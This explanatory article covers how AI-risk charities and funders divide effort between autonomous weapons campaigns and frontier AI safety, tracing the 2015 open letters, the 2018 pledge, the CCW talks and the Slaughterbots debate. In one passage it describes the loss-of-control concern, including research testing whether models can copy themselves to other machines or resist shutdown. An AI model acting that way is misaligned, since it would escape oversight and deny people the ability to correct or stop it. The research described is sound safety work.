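# How AI risk organizations and funders divide effort between autonomous weapons and frontier AI

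## Autonomous weapons, military AI and frontier AI as separate causes

Since the early 2010s, charities, research institutes and private donors have spent money and time trying to prevent disasters involving artificial intelligence (AI). Some focus on weapons that select and attack targets without a human. Others focus on the most capable general-purpose AI models, the technology behind chatbots. A few have done both, or have moved from weapons to general-purpose models. Preparing for arms-control talks in Geneva and testing models both take limited money and staff time, so each group has had to decide, explicitly or by default, how much effort to give each cause.

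The argument over that choice uses the terms autonomous weapon, military AI and frontier AI, which overlap in awkward ways.

### What the terms cover

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same definition, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how these weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or weight, and it fires when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. Close-in weapon systems, the guns that warships use as a last defence against missiles, can work this way. Dozens of countries have had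 them at sea for years, according to a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, three researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

A weapon can meet this definition without using AI. A landmine does, because a footstep sets it off and nobody chooses the victim. Much of the campaigning concerns a narrower group, *anti-personnel autonomous weapons*, which are designed to target people rather than vehicles, missiles or other machines.

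*Military AI* means all military uses of AI. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on the subject lists autonomous weapons alongside decision-support systems, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Some of these uses are routine and don't involve attacking anyone. During the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the US military used a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to plan the transport of supplies. According to Maas and colleagues, the Pentagon's research agency claimed that this one program had paid back thirty years of investment in AI.

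*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of developing them. Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic, is an example. Where the frontier begins is a matter of convention. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international body based in Beijing, defines it by capability and sets no threshold for computing power. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A numerical threshold is easier to check, but it will become outdated as hardware and methods improve.

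Defense Llama sits across two of these categories. Scale AI, a US data company, built it on Llama 3, a general-purpose language model from Meta. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list it among systems that developers have demonstrated, and give its uses as command, targeting and the synthesis of reports. It is military AI, and it comes out of the same line of work as the civilian frontier models. (Strictly, it would miss California's threshold. Meta reported about 4 × 10^25 operations for the largest Llama 3 model.)

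The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes software that helps a human decide, such as a language model that gives targeting advice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want closer oversight of any system that meets two conditions. The system must depend on machine learning in ways that bring AI-specific risks, and the machine learning must contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a human supervises. The language model could easily meet both conditions. A landmine meets neither, though it fits the ICRC's definition. Any total for "work on autonomous weapons" therefore depends on which of these boundaries it uses.

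### The harms each cause is meant to prevent

The humanitarian case against autonomous weapons starts from the fact that whoever activates one may not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where, as the web summary of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* points out. The laws of war require a commander to distinguish fighters from civilians and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. It is hard to see how she can do that for a strike she cannot foresee. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds that handing life-and-death decisions to a machine diminishes the user's moral agency and the dignity of the person killed. Better sensors might answer much of the legal objection, but they would not address the ethical one.

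According to the ICRC, militaries generally use autonomous weapons other than mines against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and human operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time. The concern is that militaries are moving towards swarms, a wider range of targets and offensive use of loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition that is widely used in Ukraine and reportedly has AI-based targeting.

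Escalation between great powers is a separate problem, which could begin without any unlawful killing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an armed AI system on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. The advocacy page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* cites a war game at RAND, an American research institute, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. War games are fairly weak evidence about real crises, but there is little other evidence, and the worst case is nuclear war. Maas and colleagues judge that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because the swarms remain uncompetitive with existing means of mass destruction. They see much more potential for catastrophe in combining AI with nuclear weapons and their command systems.

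That finding matters for donors because a ban on weapons that select their own targets would not cover an early-warning program that gives a general bad advice. People who worry mainly about escalation therefore tend to favour confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notification or shared testing standards, that rival states take to try to prevent accidents.

The central fear about frontier AI is loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the phrase for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control and people have no clear way of regaining it. Such scenarios need not involve a military. Researchers look for early signs by testing whether models can copy themselves to other machines or resist a shutdown, but the same document acknowledges that assessing the risk is still more a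 matter of prediction than an empirical science. The most extreme concern is *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future potential. The researchers, organizations and donors who make reducing it their stated priority can be called the existential-risk community.

There is also no agreement on how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe. California's law sets the threshold at 50 or more people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage. Maas and colleagues set it at a million or more deaths across several regions of the world. A drone swarm attack could kill many times more people than California's threshold requires and still not meet Maas and colleagues' definition.

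Research on these harms has developed largely separately. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has eight chapters on the risks of general-purpose AI, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, but none on military use. The World Internet Conference calls military applications an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them as beyond its research focus. Maas and colleagues found that researchers studying global catastrophe had, with few exceptions, concentrated on future systems with general human-level abilities and paid little attention to military AI.

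### How effective altruists compare causes

Much of the money in this story comes from people close to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its usual way of comparing causes has three parts. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how far extra resources would go towards solving it, and neglectedness is how little money and work it already receives. With suitable units, the three multiply into the quantity a donor wants:

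$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The terms on the right cancel, so the equation is true by construction, and the difficulty lies in estimating them. To use invented numbers, suppose frontier AI safety receives $100 million a year and work on autonomous weapons receives $5 million. A donor with $1 million could raise the first budget by 1% or the second by 20%. If each 1% of extra resources solves 0.1% of the problem in either field, the gift would solve 0.1% of the frontier problem or 2% of the weapons problem. The donor would then do more good by funding the work on autonomous weapons, unless solving the frontier problem is worth more than twenty times as much as solving the weapons problem.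 Someone who takes human extinction seriously will say it is worth far more than that, but someone who thinks loss of control is improbable, or that money can do little about it, will disagree.

The test is also easy to misuse by broadening the field when counting spending but not when estimating importance. Suppose a critic objects that the real field is military AI, which receives $50 million (also an invented figure). The gift now adds only 2% to spending and solves only 0.2% of the problem, so its advantage over frontier AI seems to shrink from twenty times to two. But the broader problem is presumably more important too, and if it is ten times as important, the gift does exactly as much good as before.

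### The organizations

The Future of Life Institute is a US nonprofit that MIT professor Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It campaigns and gives grants, and has worked on both autonomous weapons and frontier AI. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is a grant-maker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long been among the largest funders of work on risks from advanced AI.

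Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organizations that has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013. It grew out of humanitarian disarmament, the movement behind the landmine ban, rather than effective altruism. Founders Pledge is a charity whose members, mostly technology entrepreneurs, promise to donate part of the proceeds when they sell their companies. Its researchers advise members on where to give, and one researcher, Christian Ruhl, wrote a report on the risks of autonomous weapons and military AI.

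### The Geneva forum and its consensus rule

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its prohibitions are in separate protocols, five so far, and states can add more, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In 1995, states added a protocol banning lasers designed to blind before any army had used one, and campaigners would like them to do the same for autonomous weapons. A group of governmental experts has examined autonomous weapons since 2017.

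The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block an agreement. In 2023 Russia held up even the rules of procedure, and that year's meeting lost more than a day as a result, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the review conference of November 2026 agreed to two more years of work without committing to binding rules.

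The rule has some merit. The Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* (2017) notes that the CCW's protocol on mines binds China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, all of which refused to join the separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. States that lose patience can negotiate outside the CCW, as Norway and others did in 2007 to ban cluster munitions. They had a treaty within about fifteen months, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A donor's view of how tractable a weapons treaty is will depend a good deal on how much they value one without those three countries.

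### What "effort" can mean

Money is the obvious measure of how an organization divides its effort, since grants and accounts leave a record, but it has two weaknesses. Many grants are for *general support*, which the recipient may spend on any of its work, so outsiders can't confidently assign them to a cause. The same sum also pays for different amounts of work, because experiments on large models need expensive computing, while a delegation to Geneva needs travel and lodging.

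Staff time better reflects what an organization attends to, but few organizations publish who works on what. Campaigns, meaning open letters, films and lobbying, can reach millions of people for little money, so they make a cause look larger than its budget. Publications show what researchers study but cover almost no private diplomacy, including Track II dialogue, the unofficial talks between experts from rival states, which relies heavily on discretion.

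These measures can easily give different results for a single organization. An institute might give $20 million to university laboratories for research on frontier models and also pay three people to lobby diplomats and make short films about drones. Someone who read only its accounts would call it a funder of frontier AI safety, while someone who read only its press coverage would take it for a disarmament group.

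## The 2015 open letter and the pledges that followed

The Future of Life Institute worked on both causes from its first full year. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and invited Heather Roff, a researcher at the University of Denver, to speak about autonomous weapons. Roff belonged to one of the groups that had founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

### The January letter and the research grants

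The institute followed the conference with an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calling for more research on making AI systems do what people want. The letter doesn't mention weapons, but the attached research agenda does. Its main drafters were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford; and Max Tegmark, the institute's president.

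In that agenda, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) put autonomous weapons among the short-term questions of law and ethics. They asked whether such weapons could comply with humanitarian law, and whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban them and enforce the ban. They also raised the technical problem of keeping *meaningful human control*, which requires a human to retain real judgement over each use of force. States have never formally agreed on this standard. The agenda covered AI with human-like breadth under a separate long-term heading. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that the probability of such AI need only be non-negligible to justify a modest research budget, much as people insure a house that probably won't burn down.

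The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *Artificial intelligence research call*, welcomed the questions about weapons. It also reported that more than 4,000 people had signed the letter by 18 January, up from just over 70 at its release a week earlier, the figure in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). (CSER is Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.)

On 15 January Elon Musk, one of the signatories, gave the institute $10 million for research. On 1 July it announced the first awards, about $7 million for 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Among the funded projects, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) listed several on learning human preferences by observing behaviour, one on aligning superintelligent systems with human interests, and one, led by Roff, on keeping AI-driven weapons under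 meaningful human control. A joint Oxford and Cambridge project received £1 million. *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015) described the project's subject as the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI.

Open Philanthropy paid $1,186,000 of the total. Musk had capped his share of this round at $6 million, and the reviewers had more good proposals than that would cover. The institute also had to pay out his money evenly over three years, so it would have had difficulty spending all of it if it funded any shorter projects. Open Philanthropy made the grant under its priority cause of "risks from artificial intelligence", which mainly meant risks from increasingly capable general systems, but it also listed the control of autonomous weapons among the programme's subjects. Counting the whole grant as frontier AI safety funding is therefore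 slightly inaccurate.

The grant-maker was also concerned that the research might prove useless, that attention to the field might bring counterproductive regulation, and that the institute ran entirely on volunteers. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the advisers who reviewed the applications.

### The argument of the July letter

The weapons letter was Russell's idea, according to an NPR report carried by GBH (2015). That April he had told diplomats in Geneva that AI researchers were beginning to see autonomous weapons as damaging to their reputation, as Human Rights Watch (2015) recounted. He and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced the letter on 28 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. The institute helped organize the letter, hosted it and verified the signatures.

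The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet preset criteria. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make all the targeting decisions for them.

This wording resembles the Pentagon's 2012 definition but omits some of its phrases, which *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) criticized. The Pentagon's definition covers weapons that, "once activated", select and engage targets without *further* human intervention, and it expressly includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. Without those phrases, someone could claim that switching a weapon on counts as human intervention, which would exempt almost every weapon.

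For the signatories, the key question is whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. They give only one sentence to whether robots would save soldiers' lives or make it easier to go to war. They argue that a race is "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons. Because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no expensive or scarce raw materials, the signatories expect that all significant military powers will be able to mass-produce them cheaply. They predict that the weapons will then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market and become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow, well suited to assassinations and to killing members of a particular ethnic group.

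If one major power is enough to set off the race, a ban without the United States, Russia and China will not prevent it, unless the stigma of the ban restrains countries that never sign. A treaty outside the CCW, like the one on cluster munitions, looks much less likely to prevent the race than to protect civilians in the countries that join.

The letter also compares AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and who broadly supported the agreements that prohibit them. The signatories say most AI researchers feel the same about AI weapons, and don't want others to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. Russell likewise told NPR that the "repulsive" idea of robots hunting people could turn the public against AI research in general. People who cared mostly about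 the future of AI could accept this argument even if they expected little harm from drones.

The letter does not mention loss of control or human extinction. Its case for a ban does not depend on further advances in general-purpose AI.

The letter asks for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" exempts ship-defence guns like the Phalanx, and "beyond meaningful human control" exempts any weapon that a person adequately supervises, though what counts as adequate is unsettled. The sentry guns on South Korea's border with the North are harder to classify. According to Russell, they can track a person two miles away and can be switched to fire without human approval. A government could call them defensive because they guard a border, so a ban limited to offensive weapons might well not cover them. A ban on anti-personnel weapons would, because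 their targets are people.

### Who signed

The day after the launch, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people as signatories. The signatories included 14 current or past presidents of professional societies in the field. The institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* listed among them Stephen Hawking, Musk, Noam Chomsky, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Facebook's AI research director Yann LeCun and "the team at DeepMind", the London company that Google had bought in 2014. Most of those named had also signed the January letter. The newsletter put the $7 million in safety grants first and the weapons letter second.

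More than 2,700 researchers signed the letter within about a month, and the number had grown to only a little over 3,100 two years later. The public continued to sign, and by May 2026 the institute's page showed 34,378 signatures in total.

### Objections and replies

Jai Galliott, a philosopher and former supporter of the campaign, attacked the letter within days. He argued, among other things, that such weapons already exist and that UN bans are virtually useless. Walsh replied in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, that Galliott's example, the Phalanx, is defensive and so outside the proposed ban, and that anti-personnel mines also existed before states banned them. To show that bans can work, he pointed out that nobody was using blinding lasers on any battlefield. He also claimed that stigma had limited even the use of chemical weapons, landmines and cluster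 munitions, despite breaches and countries that never joined the bans.

Blinding lasers are a convenient example, because armies lost little by forgoing them. Autonomous drones promise a much larger military advantage. Landmines are a better comparison, since armies had relied on them for decades and many gave them up anyway.

Other critics thought autonomous weapons could make war less cruel. Evan Ackerman argued in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that nobody could prevent armed robots from existing, so the task was to make them ethical. According to Gizmodo's summary of his case, they might even fight better than humans and cause fewer casualties on both sides. A researcher who had refused to sign the letter argued in The Conversation that if military work tarnishes a field, AI "was born tarnished", because Alan Turing built his wartime machine for signals intelligence. He also noted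 that the letter leaves out most of the humanitarian case, including whether a robot can tell a fighter from a civilian and who is responsible when it kills the wrong person. He thought AI researchers were best placed to work on these questions, and that staying away from military projects would leave them unanswered.

Walsh replied to critics of a ban that they never describe where the arms race ends. That is a fair challenge to Ackerman, since giving one army ethical robots would not stop a warlord from buying unethical ones. It is less effective against the researcher who refused to sign, because a government could fund research on safer targeting while negotiating a treaty.

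Ganascia and colleagues doubted the letter's claim that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years". Existing software, they wrote, matched sensor readings against stored signatures of large objects such as tanks and radars, and couldn't judge whether civilians were nearby. They argued that if people cannot tell child soldiers from children playing at war in a photograph, a machine that learns from the same photographs won't be able to either. They expected such problems to delay the weapons, perhaps indefinitely.

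This is a good argument that a *lawful* autonomous weapon is hard to build, but it applies much less to the users of most concern in the letter. A militia that wants to kill every adult man in a village doesn't need software that weighs civilian harm. Armies also didn't wait for the hard problems to be solved, if reports of AI-based targeting on Russia's Lancet drones are right.

### The 2017 letter from company founders

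Two years later Walsh organized another letter for the IJCAI conference in Melbourne, this time signed by founders of robotics and AI companies. They included Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio of Element AI. *Killer robots* (2017), the Future of Life Institute's reprint of the press release, gives a total of 116 signatories from 26 countries, though the institute's own page for the letter lists 110. They released the letter on 21 August, the day the CCW's new group of experts had been due to meet for the first time. The UN had postponed the meeting because a few states hadn't paid their fees. Bengio said he signed partly because he worried that such weapons "would hurt the further development of AI's good applications" (Conn, 2017, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*).

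In the *Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), company founders urge states to work hard at preventing an arms race and beg them to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter doesn't call for a ban, although the press release and much of the coverage said it did. A commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, took the vague wording as a sign that the founders agreed about the danger but not the remedy. It added that cheats would ignore a ban while law-abiding states lost useful defences. The founders' request was weaker than the one researchers had made in 2015.

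### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for defence AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Korean press reports described the centre as joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. Hanwha's involvement made this more worrying because the company made cluster munitions and the SGR-A1 sentry robot, as the Future of Life Institute (2018) pointed out.

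Walsh had been asking KAIST for an explanation since early March. On 4 April he and more than 50 other researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, announced that they would boycott all collaboration with KAIST until the university's president gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" (Fortune, 2018). The Future of Life Institute helped with the campaign.

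KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied within hours that the university did not intend to build such weapons. Walsh said at first that his reply left some questions unanswered, but on 9 April the researchers called off the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

KAIST's public promise is the clearest result that any of these campaigns obtained, but it is still hard to interpret. The institute wrote afterwards that KAIST had "backtracked", while KAIST maintained that it had never planned autonomous weapons. The centre stayed open, and NDTV reported that its remaining programme covered command and control, navigation for large unmanned undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and the tracking and recognition of objects. An autonomous weapon needs to track and recognize objects, and nobody outside the centre could easily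 check what the software was for. The promise has some value because colleagues could later hold the university to it, but the researchers didn't get inspections or an end to the partnership.

### The 2018 pledge

In July 2018 the institute went further by asking companies and researchers to bind themselves, as well as calling on governments to act. Signatories of the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. They give a moral reason, that machines should not make life-and-death decisions for which nobody will be culpable, and a practical one, that the weapons would make killing easier and harder to trace.

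Tegmark announced the pledge at the 2018 IJCAI conference in Stockholm. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reported that over 160 organizations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed. The organizations included Google DeepMind, University College London and the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics. The pledge applies to weapons that kill people without a human making the final decision. According to Conn's announcement, it does not cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons. It would cover a sentry gun in automatic mode, even if the gun's owner called it defensive.

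### How the institute divided its effort in 2018

The institute's annual report for that year, *Making a Difference* (2018), shows that it divided its money differently from its activity. The list of major accomplishments opens with autonomous weapons: the pledge, the KAIST boycott, a statement at the UN talks in August, and a two-day meeting in Pretoria where 29 delegates from 20 African countries discussed autonomous weapons and the nuclear ban treaty. It also mentions the institute's short film *Slaughterbots*, which had an estimated 70 million views.

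The institute says that "AI safety is always our top priority", and its spending supports this. It spent about $3 million in 2018, most of it on ten new research projects on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Musk had given the $2 million for those grants, and none of the ten project titles mentions weapons.

The institute paid for the weapons campaign from its outreach budget, which also covered the website. A chart in the report shows 75% of spending in one category, which must be research, and no more than 12% in any other. Outreach therefore cost at most about $360,000, and the weapons campaign cost less than that. Newspaper coverage of the institute that year gave outsiders little reason to guess that the campaign was such a small part of its spending.

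### What the letters changed

Newspapers around the world covered the letters, and 244 organizations and 3,187 individuals had backed the pledge by the end of 2018. There is also some evidence of political influence. The European Parliament referred to the pledge and the earlier letters in its 2018 resolution for a ban on these weapons, although its resolutions do not bind governments.

It is harder to credit the 2015 letter and the later pledges with changing what states do. The number of countries calling for a ban rose from 19 in December 2016 to 26 by April 2018, and a later version of the pledge page lists 30. But the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was lobbying the same governments throughout, and the pledge page describes the countries' support as independent of the pledge. Tegmark wrote in the 2018 report that the UN effort to limit the weapons had "collapsed". Talks continued, but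 more than eleven years after the 2015 letter the CCW still hadn't committed to binding rules.

There is less evidence about companies. Firms that had no plans to build weapons could sign the pledge without changing their business, so a long list of signatories doesn't show that anyone gave up a contract. Some prominent signatories have since moved closer to military work. In February 2025 Google, DeepMind's owner, dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons from its published principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the change. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google and to xAI, the AI company that Musk had founded in 2023.

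None of this proves a breach. The pledge permits all other military work, including logistics, intelligence analysis and advice to human commanders. It doesn't require signatories to report what they do or let anyone check, and it doesn't define "support". A company could therefore argue that it kept the pledge even if it sold a general-purpose model to a defence ministry that later built it into a weapon.

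## The Slaughterbots film and the dispute over its scenario

The 2015 letter got newspapers interested in autonomous weapons, but Stuart Russell came to think that he and his allies were failing to explain the danger to the people who make decisions about weapons. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he said that a very senior US defence official had consulted his experts and assured Russell that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer system in the *Terminator* films. Russell was worried instead that a few people could launch as many of these weapons as they could buy, because the weapons need no human operators. He thought a film would make this clear.

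### How the film was made

Space Digital, a British film and effects company, developed Russell's one-page outline into a script. Little of the outline survived, and the sales pitch at the start of the film was the company's idea. The Future of Life Institute paid for the production. All the drones are computer-generated, even the one in the actor's hand. In an essay about his campaigning, Russell (2022) recalled that many of his AI colleagues still thought the sales pitch was real.

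The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots*, a film just under eight minutes long, came out on 13 November 2017 and premiered at that month's CCW meeting in Geneva. By 22 December it had over two million views, according to CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). The institute estimated 70 million in its report for 2018 and claimed "over 70 million" in 2021. Either the film got almost all its views in the first year or so, or the institute kept using an old estimate.

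### The scenario

The film opens with the head of StratoEnergetics, a fictional arms company, showing a palm-sized drone to an audience. The drone performs evasive maneuvers, recognizes a face and fires a shaped charge, an explosive that focuses its blast in one direction, into a mannequin's skull. The executive says a $25 million order of the drones could kill half a city and that nuclear weapons are now obsolete. News reports then show massacres that nobody can trace. Drones kill members of the US Congress from one party, and later student activists in several countries, whom the attackers identified through social media. At the end, Russell says the technology already exists in separate pieces and there is still time to prevent this future.

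The drone's lethality is the best-supported part of the scenario. Russell has said that three grams of explosive could kill a person at close range. In April 2018 a Swiss government drone centre fired a three-gram shaped charge at a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. Russell later told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that the Swiss had "made some to see if they would work", but the centre had tested the charge, not a drone that could find and attack people.

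The strategic claim, which is much more ambitious, is that autonomous weapons are "scalable". Russell argues that an attacker who wants to kill a thousand times as many people needs a thousand times as many drones but hardly any more staff. He concludes that they will become cheap weapons of mass destruction that can also target particular groups, such as all the males between 12 and 60 in a city. If he is right, donors who care mostly about global catastrophes have a reason to fund work on the risks of these weapons. Otherwise, the case for funding depends on the laws of war and the risk of escalation, which such donors may consider less important.

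### Feasibility and military demand

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, criticised the film in the magazine IEEE Spectrum on 22 December 2017. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, had led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He thought the film worked very well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), a commentary by an engineer who opposes a ban, quotes the four assumptions that Scharre disputed: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences exist, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

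Russell wrote a reply in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the institute. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes long passages of it.

Scharre accepted that the underlying technology exists, but the Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction that was 25 or 30 years away. Russell thought that within a few months he could build a single quadcopter that would enter a building, find a particular person and deliver a rose to them. He guessed that a wartime crash programme could mass-produce an armed version in less than two years.

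One of his reasons is that a weapon can be much less reliable than a self-driving car. If a drone succeeds 80% of the time, an attacker can send three, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.8)^3 = 99.2\%$$

Even if each drone is only 50% reliable, at least one of three will succeed 87.5% of the time, provided their failures are independent. But a closed window that stops one drone will probably stop the other two.

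To argue that governments would build such weapons, Russell and his co-authors pointed to the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan, already in mass production. It needed a radio link to its operator, but a Pentagon programme called CODE aimed to let drones work with only intermittent contact. They also cited a 2016 test in which three US fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones that flew as a swarm. The drones were unarmed, but Russell and his co-authors found it hard to see why anyone would need 103 of them in close formation just for reconnaissance.

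The Perdix argument is weak, because a swarm could also serve as decoys or jam enemy radar. Scharre is right that an army that buys Switchblades to use against soldiers isn't trying to acquire a weapon of mass destruction. But an army with a huge stock of small anti-personnel drones that no longer need pilots could use them against civilians, so its original intentions matter less than he suggests. The war in Ukraine has since shown that armies want small drones in very large numbers, which favours Russell's side. However, the drone in the film, with its face recognition and three-gram charge, is a more specific product. A sceptic commenting on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that three years after the film nobody was publicly developing such a drone.

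### Countermeasures

Scharre dismissed the idea that people would be helpless. He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or ensnare small drones, and that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the ones in the film. To counter the film's larger drones, which blow holes in walls for the smaller ones, he suggested adding more layers of defence. He later told Breaking Defense that people have more incentive to invest in countermeasures as a threat grows.

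Russell knew of no effective countermeasure. Crowder asked whether the fictional executive's claim that nothing could stop the drones was just salesmanship. Russell agreed that an executive would say that, but added that the US Navy's laser could shoot down only one fairly large drone at a time, and that designers could probably harden drones against electromagnetic pulses. Crowder suggested sending up defensive swarms, much as fighter planes intercept bombers. Russell replied that the swarms would need to be in place almost everywhere someone might attack.

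In their joint reply, Russell and his co-authors compared the problem with the Blitz. They wrote that after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties against British cities, countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective, worse than at the beginning. Britain later had more success against the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb that Germany used to attack London in 1944. Within about two and a half months, British guns and fighters were destroying most of the V-1s, but the bombs had already killed thousands of people.

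Scharre has the better argument about military bases and government buildings, which can have nets, guns and jammers, but Russell is more convincing about civilians. Chicken wire over a window doesn't protect someone walking to work, and no city could quickly put defences on every street. Jamming a drone's radio link also achieves little if the drone doesn't need a pilot. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops low-cost drones, called defence against them "a hard research problem" and urged governments to begin the research before they needed it.

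### Terrorists and the black market

Russell and his co-authors expected mass-produced drones to cost less than AK-47s and to be much cheaper to use, because nobody has to train, house or feed a drone. They thought the terrorist group ISIS, which had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, could probably have bought millions of drones on the black market. To do that, ISIS would have had to find willing sellers and spend its entire budget on drones that cost no more than about $1,000 each.

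Although Scharre criticized the film, he thought nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. He doubted that they could obtain military-grade swarms or coordinate a large attack. Russell agreed that small numbers of autonomous weapons would get easier to make. But he thought terrorists with only a few dozen drones would have no reason to make them autonomous, since human pilots were still more effective, and that autonomy becomes necessary only for attacks with tens of thousands of drones.

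The attacks on record at the time fit this account, because none of them required software that recognizes people. ISIS had put explosives on small drones, and someone had tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two drones. According to War on the Rocks, the drones that rebels used to attack Russian bases in Syria relied on preprogrammed GPS to reach a fixed target.

Scharre's argument is therefore stronger on this point, at least until a government mass-produces the weapons. Terrorists could then buy or steal what they couldn't make themselves.

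### Whether a treaty would help

Scharre argued that a ban wouldn't stop terrorists from building crude weapons. He also doubted that a ban would cover the drones in the film, because they kill only the people their users select and so are fairly discriminate. The second objection isn't convincing, because states could ban weapons that choose human targets without a person's decision, however accurate the weapons are, and such a ban would cover the film's drones.

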